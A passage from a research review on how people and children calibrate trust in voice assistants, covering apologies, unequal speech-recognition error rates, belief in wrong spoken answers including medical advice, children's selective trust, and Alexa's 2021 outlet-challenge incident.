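which gives q > 0.28. By this estimate, an assistant should speak up when it thinks a mistake is somewhat more likely than one in four, and one that fails 5% of the time should certainly not ask after every request. The figure is crude, because each comparison has its own standard deviation and describes a whole session. The students also met the question only a few times. After a month in a kitchen, they might have found it much more irritating.

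A needless correction can also mislead users. Of the 30 students whose Alexa offered corrections when it had made no mistakes, 8 later said that it had made mistakes and corrected them. Some may have counted the needless question as a mistake, but others seem to have believed that Alexa had erred, and left with too low an opinion of its accuracy. Conversely, of the 30 students whose Alexa made mistakes and offered no corrections, 9 thought that it had tried to correct its mistakes.

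### Apologies and blame

Cuadra's Alexa both admitted and fixed its mistakes, so the experiment couldn't separate the value of the admission from that of the fix. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) kept the fix the same and varied the apology. Its 37 participants, mostly young women, ordered items online from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant made one mistake, confusing two items with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and got the item right on the second attempt.

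One assistant never apologized. The other four apologized either seriously or jokingly, and blamed either themselves or their engineers. The serious assistant that blamed itself said it was sorry for the inconvenience and admitted that it had trouble with words that sound the same. The serious assistant that blamed its engineers suggested that they had made an error in the previous night's update.

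Participants rated the first of these 4.22 out of 5 for intelligence and the second 3.61. They also liked the assistant that took the blame more than the one that never apologized (4.26 against 3.81). But liking was the only measure on which the best apology clearly beat no apology. The apology didn't reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent than the one that never apologized, or make people more willing to use the assistant again.

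Participants were less willing to use the assistant for their ordinary shopping when it apologized seriously but blamed its engineers (3.24) than when it didn't apologize (3.81). This contradicts Mahmood and colleagues' prediction that any apology would be better than none.

### Does an apology calibrate trust or only restore it?

An apology calibrates trust if it moves a person's expectations closer to the assistant's real reliability, which could mean lowering them. An apology that raises expectations regardless of reliability only restores trust, and a company could use it to keep people loyal to a bad product.

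Mahmood's experiment looks more like restoration. All five assistants made the same kind of mistake and recovered equally well, so the differences in rated intelligence came from what they said afterwards. An assistant that has trouble with words that sound alike will probably make the same mistake again, whereas engineers can fix a faulty update. Someone who believed both explanations might have expected fewer mistakes from the assistant that blamed the update, but participants gave that one lower ratings, perhaps because its explanation sounded like an excuse.

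Later work on chatbots built on language models has a similar gap. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people a chatbot's mistakes and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or an expression of sympathy. People generally preferred explanations. But they had no clear preference after the chatbot had invented a research article, even though the explanation in that case was useful because the chatbot admitted that it produced text from patterns in its training data without checking it. A reader who understood this would know to check the next reference too. The study measured which apology people preferred, so it doesn't show whether they would have checked.

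Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it mixed up time zones and gave a wrong reservation time than after it invented an article or made a sexist career suggestion. This seems reasonable, since a time zone error has a narrow cause, while a chatbot that invents one source may invent others.

Apologies also become less effective as failures repeat. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore a robot's reputation as failures accumulated, and a broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler attempts at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which no form of repair restored trust to its starting level, though the robot kept failing, which may have left too little time for trust to recover. This is bad news for a company that wants to keep its customers but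 mostly good for calibration, because a machine that keeps failing deserves less trust however well it apologizes.

Telling people when a system tends to fail seems more promising than expressing regret. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2003 study in which feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid both overreliance and disuse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations that supported an AI's advice. When people saw the explanations only while their trust was low, they rejected good advice 13% to 31% less often. But when they saw the explanations all the time, their decisions in a diagnosis task got worse. These experiments measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, which is necessary to test calibration and which the voice-assistant studies did not measure.

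A similar test for voice assistants would need at least two assistants with different success rates, say 70% and 95%. If both gave the same apology and people then relied more on both, the apology would have restored trust without calibrating it. An explanation of typical errors would calibrate trust if it led people to check the weaker assistant more and the stronger one less.

### The same assistant fails some people more often

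Voice assistants recognize some people's speech better than others', so no single piece of advice about how far to trust them would be right for everyone. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech-recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speakers' age and gender, which left almost 20 hours of speech.

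They measured accuracy by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person actually spoke. The average across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's worst (0.45 and 0.23), but the error rate for Black speakers was nearly double in every case. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as useless, 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

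Tests by Koenecke and colleagues suggest that the gap came from the acoustic models, the part of the software that connects sounds to words. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary and grammar didn't explain it. At least 98% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts, and publicly available language models, which the researchers used as stand-ins for the companies' own, predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better overall. The companies had probably trained their acoustic models on too little speech from Black Americans.

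Race only roughly predicts how well the software will work for a particular person. Black speakers from Rochester, New York, used few features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the white speakers' rates. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used many more of these features, and their median error rate was 0.38. The average error rate was also higher for Black men (0.41) than for Black women (0.30).

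Later measurements found the same kind of gap, though its size varied. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems in 2022 on 16 people from Washington State, who read single words inside a fixed phrase. Average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama tribe and 23% for speakers of Mexican descent. These figures are rough because each group had only four people. Error rates also differed by company. Amazon's system had error rates of 7% for white speakers and 9% for African American speakers, while Google's had 16% and 26%.

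Speech recognition has since improved for everyone, but unequally. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared nine freely available models, five of which use a large language model to turn sound into text. They tested the models on recordings of Americans from different ethnic groups reading the same sentences aloud. Every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate model got 8.45% of their words wrong, against 2.79% for white speakers. Both rates are far lower than those Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020, though reading aloud is also easier to transcribe than conversation. But the error rate for Black speakers was about three times that for white speakers, compared with a little under twice in the earlier study.

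Newer and larger models don't always help. Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper they tested made more errors on Indian-accented English than the smallest one (19.0% against 17.6%), although it was better overall. The largest version often added words that nobody said. In one case, a speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which wouldn't seem odd to someone checking the transcript.

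Differences of this size can change what is worth delegating. If errors fell on each word independently, then at the error rates Ginjala and colleagues measured, the most accurate model would get all of a five-word command right about 87% of the time for the average white speaker and 64% of the time for the average Black speaker. Suppose both could easily play a song from their phones, so that asking aloud is worthwhile only if it works more than 75% of the time. Asking would then make sense for the white speaker but not for the Black speaker. Errors actually cluster, and an assistant can often cope with a misheard "the", so it would probably work more often than this for both speakers. Still, two people with the same device and needs could rightly make opposite choices.

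People disadvantaged by this gap put in a lot of extra work. For *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), Liang and Wassink questioned 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson between 2023 and 2025. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves, and many slowed down or spoke louder. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Half said they stopped using the technology, but all of them also reported using voice technology regularly, so some probably only paused, as people did in Baughan's interviews.

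Many participants blamed themselves, even when they knew the developers hadn't considered people like them. One person in Tucson said their first thought was always "what am I doing wrong". Luger and Sellen had found the same habit among people who knew little about technology. This habit distorts calibration, because someone who blames their own speech for a failure has no reason to lower their opinion of the software. That may be one reason 81% of participants still expected systems to understand them at least 75% of the time, though some may have been stating what they thought they deserved.

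Other people's experience is also a poor guide to how much to trust an assistant. An Atlanta participant complained that people around them who weren't people of color had no trouble with the same technology. Going by those people's experience would lead the participant to trust an assistant too much, and a friend for whom it works well would trust it too little after hearing about the assistant's failures with the participant.

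## When did adults believe spoken answers that were wrong?

Adults believed wrong answers mainly when the answer seemed to fit the question and nothing exposed the mistake. Spoken answers made this more likely because they gave listeners little to check.

### One answer, heard once

Someone who only glances at a page of search results still sees the names of several websites and may notice that two of them disagree. A smart speaker usually reads out one result, often without naming the source. *Is Hearing Really Believing* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) cites an audit in which most of Alexa's responses had no identifiable source.

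A reader can also stop at a doubtful sentence or reread it, while speech moves on at its own pace. Utz adds that people in a conversation normally assume what they hear is true and don't ask for sources.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people could spot wrong answers. The researchers hired 525 online workers to judge 40 answers each from a question-answering program, and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

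Workers who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of cases correctly, barely better than guessing. When the program added its confidence and one sentence of evidence from Wikipedia, accuracy rose to 75.6% for listeners and 74.7% for readers. With a paragraph of evidence, readers reached 77.6% but listeners fell to 70.4%. Listeners therefore did as well as readers when the evidence was short, and having no evidence hurt their accuracy more than hearing a long passage did.

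Evidence didn't always help, though. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the program named Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and quoted a sentence about his birth and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant evidence like this accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors workers made when they had an explanation. Even with the best spoken explanation, workers accepted 34% of the wrong answers.

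### Medical problems put to three assistants

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) studied what people would do with the answers they got. Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 adults came to a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston. Only eight used a voice assistant regularly.

Each participant asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant for help, bringing two medication problems and one emergency to each assistant. In one problem, they needed to know what to take for a headache, given that they were allergic to nuts, had asthma and took a blood thinner. They read each problem, handed it back and kept only a card with the medical terms. They then had up to five minutes to question the assistant in their own words, as often as they liked. Afterwards they said what they would do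 next, and a doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm this could cause.

Participants named an action in 168 of 394 tasks (43%). In the rest they gave up or ran out of time. Of the 168 actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. The assistants differed greatly:

| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 136 | 129 | 129 |
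| Participant named an action | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Action could cause harm | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Action could cause death | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Median trust, from 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Alexa led to few dangerous plans because it rarely gave participants anything to act on. Siri led to the most, but a larger share of the actions participants named were harmful with Google Assistant (35%, compared with 27% for Siri).

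One emergency involved an elderly man who suddenly grabs his chest and falls down in front of the participant's house. When a participant described this to Siri, it misheard and searched the web for a garbled sentence about Watertown and somebody called Jensen. The participant then asked more simply what to do if a guy falls down. Siri transcribed every word correctly and found web pages about falls. After reading them, the participant planned to talk to the man, keep him still and press a clean rag on any bleeding.

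That is reasonable advice for a fall, but the man may have been having a heart attack, and the plan didn't include calling an ambulance. The participant had noticed the first mistake and sensibly asked a shorter question, since short questions are easier to recognize. But it didn't mention the man's chest, and nothing in the second answer drew attention to the omission.

Bickmore and colleagues analyzed 44 harmful cases. In four, an early failure had led the participant to drop important information. In nine others, the participant left something out from the start and then accepted a correct answer to an incomplete question. The researchers held the assistant solely responsible in 13 cases, the user in 20 and both in 11. In one case, a participant taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded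 that it was safe to drink until then.

The 29% figure doesn't measure how often voice assistants endanger people at home. The researchers deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants, and the judges assumed the worst outcome. Nobody was really ill, and participants couldn't ring a doctor or do a separate web search. The study also tested more than spoken answers, because Siri ran on an iPad and showed web pages. Several participants said they trusted Siri because they could see how it had transcribed their question and choose among websites, but they still made dangerous plans.

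*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), a later experiment, tested two ways to make people more careful. Each of the 32 participants read four medical questions aloud to simulated assistants, which replied with harmful advice taken from the first study. Participants said they would follow the advice in 54 of 128 trials (42%).

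Each assistant first repeated the question, either correctly or in garbled form. Participants accepted the advice in 33 of 64 trials after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. With so few people, chance could explain some of this difference, but it makes sense that a correct repetition would reassure people. People can check a timer by hearing the duration repeated, but when an assistant repeats a question about a drug, that shows only that it recognized the words.

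Half of the trials ended with a warning that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the warning, compared with 4 of the 64 without it. Such warnings may not always work as well. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) describes a study in which spoken warnings about misinformation were ineffective. Some of Bickmore's participants also said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

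### The same words, heard and read

Gaiser and Utz tested whether speech itself makes an answer more believable. In their first experiment, 399 people in Germany received six answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. One group read them as search results, and the other heard an Alexa voice read the same text aloud. Three of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 398 people.

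| | Read | Heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| False answers, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| True answers, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False answers, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Overall, listeners rated answers about 0.2 points higher than readers did, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the difference came from the false answers. In the first experiment, listeners and readers found true answers equally credible, so speech mainly made people worse at telling true from false. This was a small failure of calibration. Readers also rated the false answers above 5 out of 7, so most of the misplaced belief would have existed without speech.

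The second experiment did not reproduce some of the other results. In the first, readers marked down answers that named no source while listeners didn't, but in the second, readers didn't either. Listeners in the first experiment also rated the speaker as more credible than readers rated the search engine, but the second found no reliable difference. Earlier research was also mixed. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study of messaging apps that found no difference in credibility between audio and text, and studies of online news in which people rated text more favourably.

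Other experiments suggest that speech is more persuasive than writing. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) reports earlier work in which people trusted speech more than text or charts, and sometimes made riskier decisions after hearing it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes studies in which spoken recommendations for brownies, blenders and beer influenced people more than written ones, even when a computer generated the voice. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing* (2026), Gaiser's doctoral research found that people rarely question a smart speaker's answers, and that tools for checking those answers help only if people bother to use them.

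It is unclear why speech has this effect. A humanlike voice may make the content seem more real, or listening may take up attention people need to judge what they hear. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since shorter answers would make listening easier but wouldn't make the voice less humanlike.

### How often were the answers wrong?

Believing an assistant about health could do harm because its answers were often wrong. In their 2021 paper, Bickmore and colleagues list audits on subjects from vaccines to first aid in which assistants gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time. The range is wide partly because the auditors asked different questions and marked the answers differently.

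*Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, a 2021 audit, tested four assistants with 14 questions each. Alexa gave clinically appropriate advice on four, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana on three each, and Siri on two. *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* tested the same four assistants in February 2023 with eight questions about cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Only 9 of the 32 responses suggested calling emergency services, and only 4 gave spoken instructions. ChatGPT, questioned by text, gave instructions for six of the eight questions.

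These audits overstate how often people would have believed something false, because they also count failures to answer. An assistant that says it doesn't know how to resuscitate someone has failed badly in an emergency without misleading anyone.

Naming a source didn't always protect listeners from wrong answers. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (October 2024) reported that Alexa had credited the Australian Associated Press with the claim that US regulators had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists. The news agency had published that claim to debunk it. A listener who noted the source would have had more reason to believe the answer. Amazon said its systems had taken such statements out of context a very small number of times, and that it had fixed the errors.

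The rebuilt assistants have done better on well-known falsehoods. In *Risky AI*, a study for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice systems on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. They presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request for a radio script treating the claim as true. In 60 attempts each, Alexa+ never repeated a false claim, while ChatGPT Voice did so 13 times and Google's Gemini Live 14 times.

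Most of those failures were radio scripts, and someone who asks for a false script isn't fooled by it. On neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed only 5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. However, all 20 claims were circulating widely enough for NewsGuard to have catalogued them, so the test is little help in judging mistakes on obscure subjects.

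Two reviewers ran into such mistakes in 2026. In Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar*, Alexa+ confidently told the reviewer that Lake Neufeld in Austria was only a few metres deep. It is 24 metres deep, and the reviewer noticed the error only because they knew people dive there. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue asked how to see past commands, and Alexa+ described a series of buttons that didn't exist. Pogue needed no prior knowledge to catch this error, because anyone who follows the instructions will find the buttons missing.

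### Why refuse the call but believe the fact?

The same difference may explain why people wouldn't let an assistant dial a number but would believe what it told them. A misdialled call is as obvious as a missed reminder, but people may not notice a wrong fact.

The most direct evidence comes from Amazon. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues had 23 Alexa owners rate its responses from 1 to 5 in a laboratory in 2019. The 471 responses that the researchers marked as possibly irrelevant averaged 2.86, while the only seven they marked as possibly untrue or unfounded averaged 4.71.

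Alexa told one participant living in the Seattle area that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours away by car. The participant gave the answer a 5. Another asked for the weather in Mordor, a fictional land in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and gave the weather for Vidor, Texas, and the participant, who had never heard of Mordor, concluded that Mordor was in Texas. A third asked several times who held the Seattle Mariners' home run record. Alexa couldn't find the statistic, so the participant began to think it didn't exist.

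Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Let p be the share of requests that an assistant gets right, and d the share of its mistakes that the user notices. To the user, the assistant's success rate then appears to be

1 − d(1 − p).

Suppose an assistant gets 80% of both calls and factual questions right. A user who notices every wrong call will see an 80% success rate for calls. If the same user notices only one in ten wrong facts, the assistant will seem to get 98% of factual questions right. The user may rightly refuse to delegate calls but still act on factual answers, which are no more reliable. More experience will only make the user more confident in the 98% figure.

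The trust ratings in Bickmore's first study fit this account. Alexa openly failed at most tasks, and participants gave it the lowest possible median rating. They gave Siri a 6, although more than a quarter of the actions they named after using it could have caused harm. Survey participants in Baughan's study knew from the story that the assistant had given a wrong answer, and they rated its ability poorly.

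But this evidence is mostly indirect. Seven responses is a very small sample, and a high rating doesn't prove that the participant believed the answer. The people who refused to delegate calls and those who found false answers credible were mostly in different studies. Pradhan's older adults showed both attitudes, doubting Alexa's reminders while asking it about their medicines, but there were only seven of them.

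Panfili and colleagues suggest another explanation: many participants seemed to think of Alexa as a way to access the internet. People would then trust a spoken fact because they trust web searches, but blame the assistant for a misdialled call. If people don't notice errors, an assistant could lower their trust to the right level by telling them later which of its answers were wrong. If they think the answers come straight from the internet, they may also need to learn that the assistant selects one answer from many and can select a bad one.

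## How do children decide whether to trust a voice assistant?

Children as young as three or four notice whether a source has been right, and by seven or eight many also consider what the question is about. But they mostly ask voice assistants about things they don't know, so they often can't tell whether an answer was right.

*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which preschoolers asked more than 76 questions an hour, and a 2025 survey in which 41% of American children had a smart speaker at home. Unlike a search engine, a smart speaker can answer children who haven't learned to read.

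### Which one is the Toma?

Psychologists call believing one informant over another because of evidence about the two "selective trust". Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, studied it in 42 five-year-olds at their daycare centres.

In the classic experiment, a child watches two women name familiar objects. One calls a car a car and a dog a dog, while the other calls the car a ball and the dog an apple. Two unfamiliar objects then appear. Each woman points to a different one and says "This is the Toma", and the experimenter asks the child which one is the Toma. The researchers made the word up, so the child can judge only by how accurate each woman has been.

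When two people disagree, preschoolers usually side with the one who has been accurate. Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) review experiments on this in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* and conclude that the preference is robust by age four. Younger children have more trouble when there is only one informant. In one experiment, three-year-olds kept following a person's advice about where an object was hidden even after eight wrong hints.

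Some psychologists suspect that children stop paying attention to a woman who names familiar objects wrongly, and so never learn the new word she teaches. Schütte and colleagues tested this by reversing the order. Two women first disagreed about which object was a "Mido", and the children learned both claims before one woman named familiar objects correctly and the other named them wrongly. Of the 37 children who chose one object, 29 chose the one the accurate woman had pointed to, and 16 of those 29 gave her accuracy as their reason. Many five-year-olds can therefore reconsider something they heard earlier once they learn that its source is unreliable. They would need this ability if a voice assistant told them later which of its answers had been wrong.

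Real assistants are harder to judge because they all get some answers right and some wrong. An assistant that answers 80% of questions correctly has a 41% chance of getting four in a row right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which would make it look perfect. A child also can't spot a mistake without already knowing the right answer.

Accuracy can also win trust that it doesn't justify. With the parents' consent, Mou and colleagues had a woman the children didn't know visit a kindergarten and invite them to fetch a gift from a car outside. She first told each child their parents' names, either correctly or incorrectly. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% of those who heard the right names left with her, compared with only one child who heard the wrong names. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% left after hearing the right names and 57% after hearing the wrong ones, a difference that chance could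 explain. The older children paid more attention to accuracy, as older children later did in the experiment with the Toma, even though a stranger who knows their parents' names isn't necessarily safe to follow.

### An assistant in place of a person

Other researchers have replaced one of the people with a voice assistant. Some measured whom children ask and others whom they believe, and the two don't always match.

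Very young children can distrust a machine that has made mistakes. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, averaging about four years old, to a voice assistant, a robot or a human. Within each group, some children had an accurate informant and others an inaccurate one. The children trusted accurate assistants and robots and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted even inaccurate humans. Geng and colleagues think that children this age weigh social considerations as well as accuracy. Children may have social reasons to go along with an adult that don't apply to a device.

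Older children also consider what a question is about. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two experiments, each with 40 children aged four or five and 40 aged seven or eight. In one, the children heard an unfamiliar voice assistant and a friend of the experimenter answer the same kinds of question, and said which one they believed. In the other, they chose which one to ask. Some questions were about facts, and others were about the experimenter. In both experiments, the older children were more likely than the younger ones to rely on the assistant for facts and on the friend for information about the experimenter.

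This is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity, since a friend knows things about a person that an assistant can't look up. The younger children made this distinction less well. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) reported that they trusted the assistant even for personal information about the researcher, and saw it as more humanlike than the older children did.

It isn't clear what the older children had learned. Their choice of whom to ask was unrelated to whether they had an assistant at home or to how much they thought each informant could know. Most came from white, upper-middle-class families, so the ages may differ for children from other backgrounds.

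Haber and colleagues describe a smaller study in which about 30 five- and six-year-olds could learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. The children preferred to ask the Echo but showed no significant preference for its answers. That would be sensible, because a child can ask whichever source is handiest and still judge the answer on its merits. But the study was too small to show that the children believed both equally. Even if 20 of 30 children had favoured the Echo's answers and 10 the person's, the difference would not have been significant, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

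### Does a better explanation win?

Haber and colleagues' own experiments were much larger, with 310 children aged four to six. Over a video call, each child picked the assistant they knew most about from Alexa, Siri and Google Home. The experimenter then raised five science questions, such as how fish breathe under water, and the child said for each one whether they would rather ask the assistant or a person. That person was "a child like you" for 143 children and a teacher at their school for the other 167.

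The experimenter next read out one explanation from each informant, and the child said whose they liked. One explanation was always circular, meaning it mostly repeated the question. For example, the circular explanation of why lights come on was that the switch is on and gives us light. The better one was that the switch completes a circuit, so electricity can flow.

Most children chose to ask the assistant and liked its explanations more, whether the alternative was another child or a teacher. One called their favourite "more smarter than five billion teachers". At the end, the children said whether each informant had been good at explaining. In the table, "good" means that a clear majority said so, and "divided" means that there was no clear majority:

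| Informant | After circular explanations | After better explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant, paired with a child | Good | Good |
| Child | Divided | Divided |
| Assistant, paired with a teacher | Good | Good |
| Teacher | Divided | Good |

Children rated the assistant well even when its explanations were circular, but they did not do the same for the teacher. Haber and colleagues suggest that children use the quality of an explanation to judge whether a person is knowledgeable, but don't always judge a device this way. They may think of the device as a tool that fetches information quickly, and not take a poor explanation as a sign of ignorance. The results in the table fit this idea. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience in Children’s Use* (2025) also cites the view that young children often assess the informant instead of the information.

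Another part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. On the first question, children sided with the teacher significantly more often when the teacher had the better explanation, while siding with the assistant showed no significant difference. But every child who didn't side with the teacher sided with the assistant, so the two results can't be independent.

Suppose 100 children hear the assistant give the better explanation, and 85 side with the assistant and 15 with the teacher. Another 100 hear the teacher give the better explanation, and 65 side with the assistant and 35 with the teacher. Both counts differ by 20 children, but only the difference in the teacher's count is statistically significant. Chance would produce a gap like the one between 15 and 35 less than one time in a hundred, and a gap like the one between 85 and 65 about one time in eight. When Haber and colleagues counted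 all five questions, children did side with the assistant more often when it had the better explanation than when the teacher did.

The circular explanations were poor but true, so the experiment can't show whether children would believe an assistant that was wrong. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favoured the assistant. The children knew the assistant's brand, while the teacher was a generic picture, and some children may have guessed that the study was about assistants. They always said whom they would ask before hearing the explanations, so some may have stuck with their first choice. They also never heard an assistant's voice, so the results don't include any persuasive effect it might have.

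An earlier study found nearly the opposite. *Why kids don't trust Alexa* (Basu, 2019), an MIT Technology Review article, describes an experiment by Danovitch and two colleagues with Chinese children aged five to eight. The children overwhelmingly trusted a teacher, even when the teacher was wrong, and preferred other children to the internet, according to the extract in MacDailyNews' *Why kids don't trust Siri or Alexa* (2019). Basu attributes their trust in the teacher to the strong relationship children have with their teacher.

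The two experiments differed in country, year and the age of the children, and "the internet" is more abstract than an Alexa device at home. Age may explain some of the difference in results. Haber and colleagues report that six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, though the margins of error for this comparison include no difference.

### What children did at home

In experiments, children can only choose between informants, but at home they can talk to a smart speaker about anything. Haber and colleagues describe a home study in which 18 families with a five- or six-year-old received one. Science and technology accounted for 24% of the children's questions, practical matters such as the weather for 18%, and personal information for 9%.

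Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, also studied 18 families, most of whom had owned a Google Home for at least six months. They interviewed the families and collected logs from 34 adults and 25 children. The adults mostly played music and controlled home devices. The children mostly made small talk, told the speaker how they felt and tried to understand it as a person. Children aged five to seven gave it human qualities and grew attached to it, while older children treated it as a machine and invented ways to test its intelligence. Some other families couldn't take part because a family member refused to share their logs, so the families in the study were probably more comfortable with the device than most.

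In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017), Druga, Breazeal and colleagues had already found a difference by age among 26 children aged 3 to 10 who tried Alexa, Google Home, a toy robot and a chatbot. The children played in groups of four or five with their parents in the room, according to Joho the Blog's *Stefania Druga on how kids can help teach us about AI*. Most of the older children thought the devices were smarter than themselves, while the younger ones weren't sure. They also found the devices friendly and truthful.

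A child can consider a device truthful even when it is wrong, because misunderstanding a question involves no intent to deceive. A child who looks only for lies would miss this kind of mistake. Some children also thought that two Alexa speakers were separate individuals. These children would have no reason to trust one speaker less because of the other's mistakes, even though both ran the same software.

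Children run their own selective-trust experiments when they test an assistant. Basu reports that Danovitch's four-year-old son asked Siri, "What color shirt am I wearing?" The boy knew the answer, so he could judge the reply. But Siri couldn't see the shirt, so failing this test wouldn't mean it was less reliable on other subjects, such as geography.

Asking an assistant about unicorns and other fantasy creatures may mislead children in the same way. Companies often programmed assistants to answer "I don't know" when asked about Santa or the tooth fairy, and MIT Technology Review reports that this made them seem less trustworthy to children. Admitting ignorance usually helps people judge how much to trust a source, but here the companies were avoiding an awkward subject, so the answer was poor evidence of what the assistant knew about other subjects, such as fish.

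Researchers at the University of Washington found that when an assistant failed to understand children, they kept trying and treated the device as a conversation partner. Studies cited by Haber and colleagues found that children also reworded their questions to get an accurate answer. The adults Luger and Sellen studied, however, often gave up on a task after a few failures. A persistent child has more chances to discover what an assistant can do, but may also come to think that the right words would fix any failure.

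Parents may encourage this view. In research that Garg and Sengupta review, parents helped by suggesting or demonstrating new wordings, which teaches a child how to get an answer but not how to judge it. Haber and colleagues suspect that children often watch adults question an assistant but rarely hear them doubt the reply. They suggest that a teacher who asks an assistant about the weather should wonder aloud where the information comes from, then take the class outside to check. They are still designing these lessons, so nobody yet knows whether they would make children more careful with answers they can't check firsthand.

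### How a warning became a dare

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were doing physical challenges set by a PE teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot. When the girl asked Alexa for another challenge, it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Gizmodo's *Amazon Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play* reports that two teenagers who tried the stunt scorched outlets at their Massachusetts high school and faced arson charges. Livdahl's daughter knew not to try it, and her mother was with her.

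XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play* explains that Alexa searched the web because it had no prepared reply to the request. The search found a January 2020 news article about a dare spreading on TikTok. 9to5Mac looked up the article and found that it was a warning to parents. Its headline called the dare unthinkable, and right after the passage Alexa read out, the writer told readers not to attempt it. Alexa's software extracted the sentence that began "The challenge is simple", left out the rest, and added an introduction saying that this came from the web and naming the site.

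Alexa described the dare accurately and credited the right article, but it left out the warning. Because the girl had asked for something to do, the description became an instruction. Anyone who opened the page would have seen the headline, but a listener couldn't.

Amazon changed Alexa's response within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). When XDA Developers repeated the request, Alexa gave an error message. 9to5Mac's speaker offered a Fortnite game or a definition of the word "challenge". Google Assistant gave Gizmodo harmless puzzles, such as choosing a film to live in, that its developers seemed to have written in advance.

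Prepared replies work well for requests that many children make, but developers can't foresee every request. Correcting one answer also doesn't fix the process that produced it. For example, Full Fact retested Alexa in October 2024 and found that the wrong answers it had reported earlier that month were gone, but Alexa still misused fact checks on other subjects.

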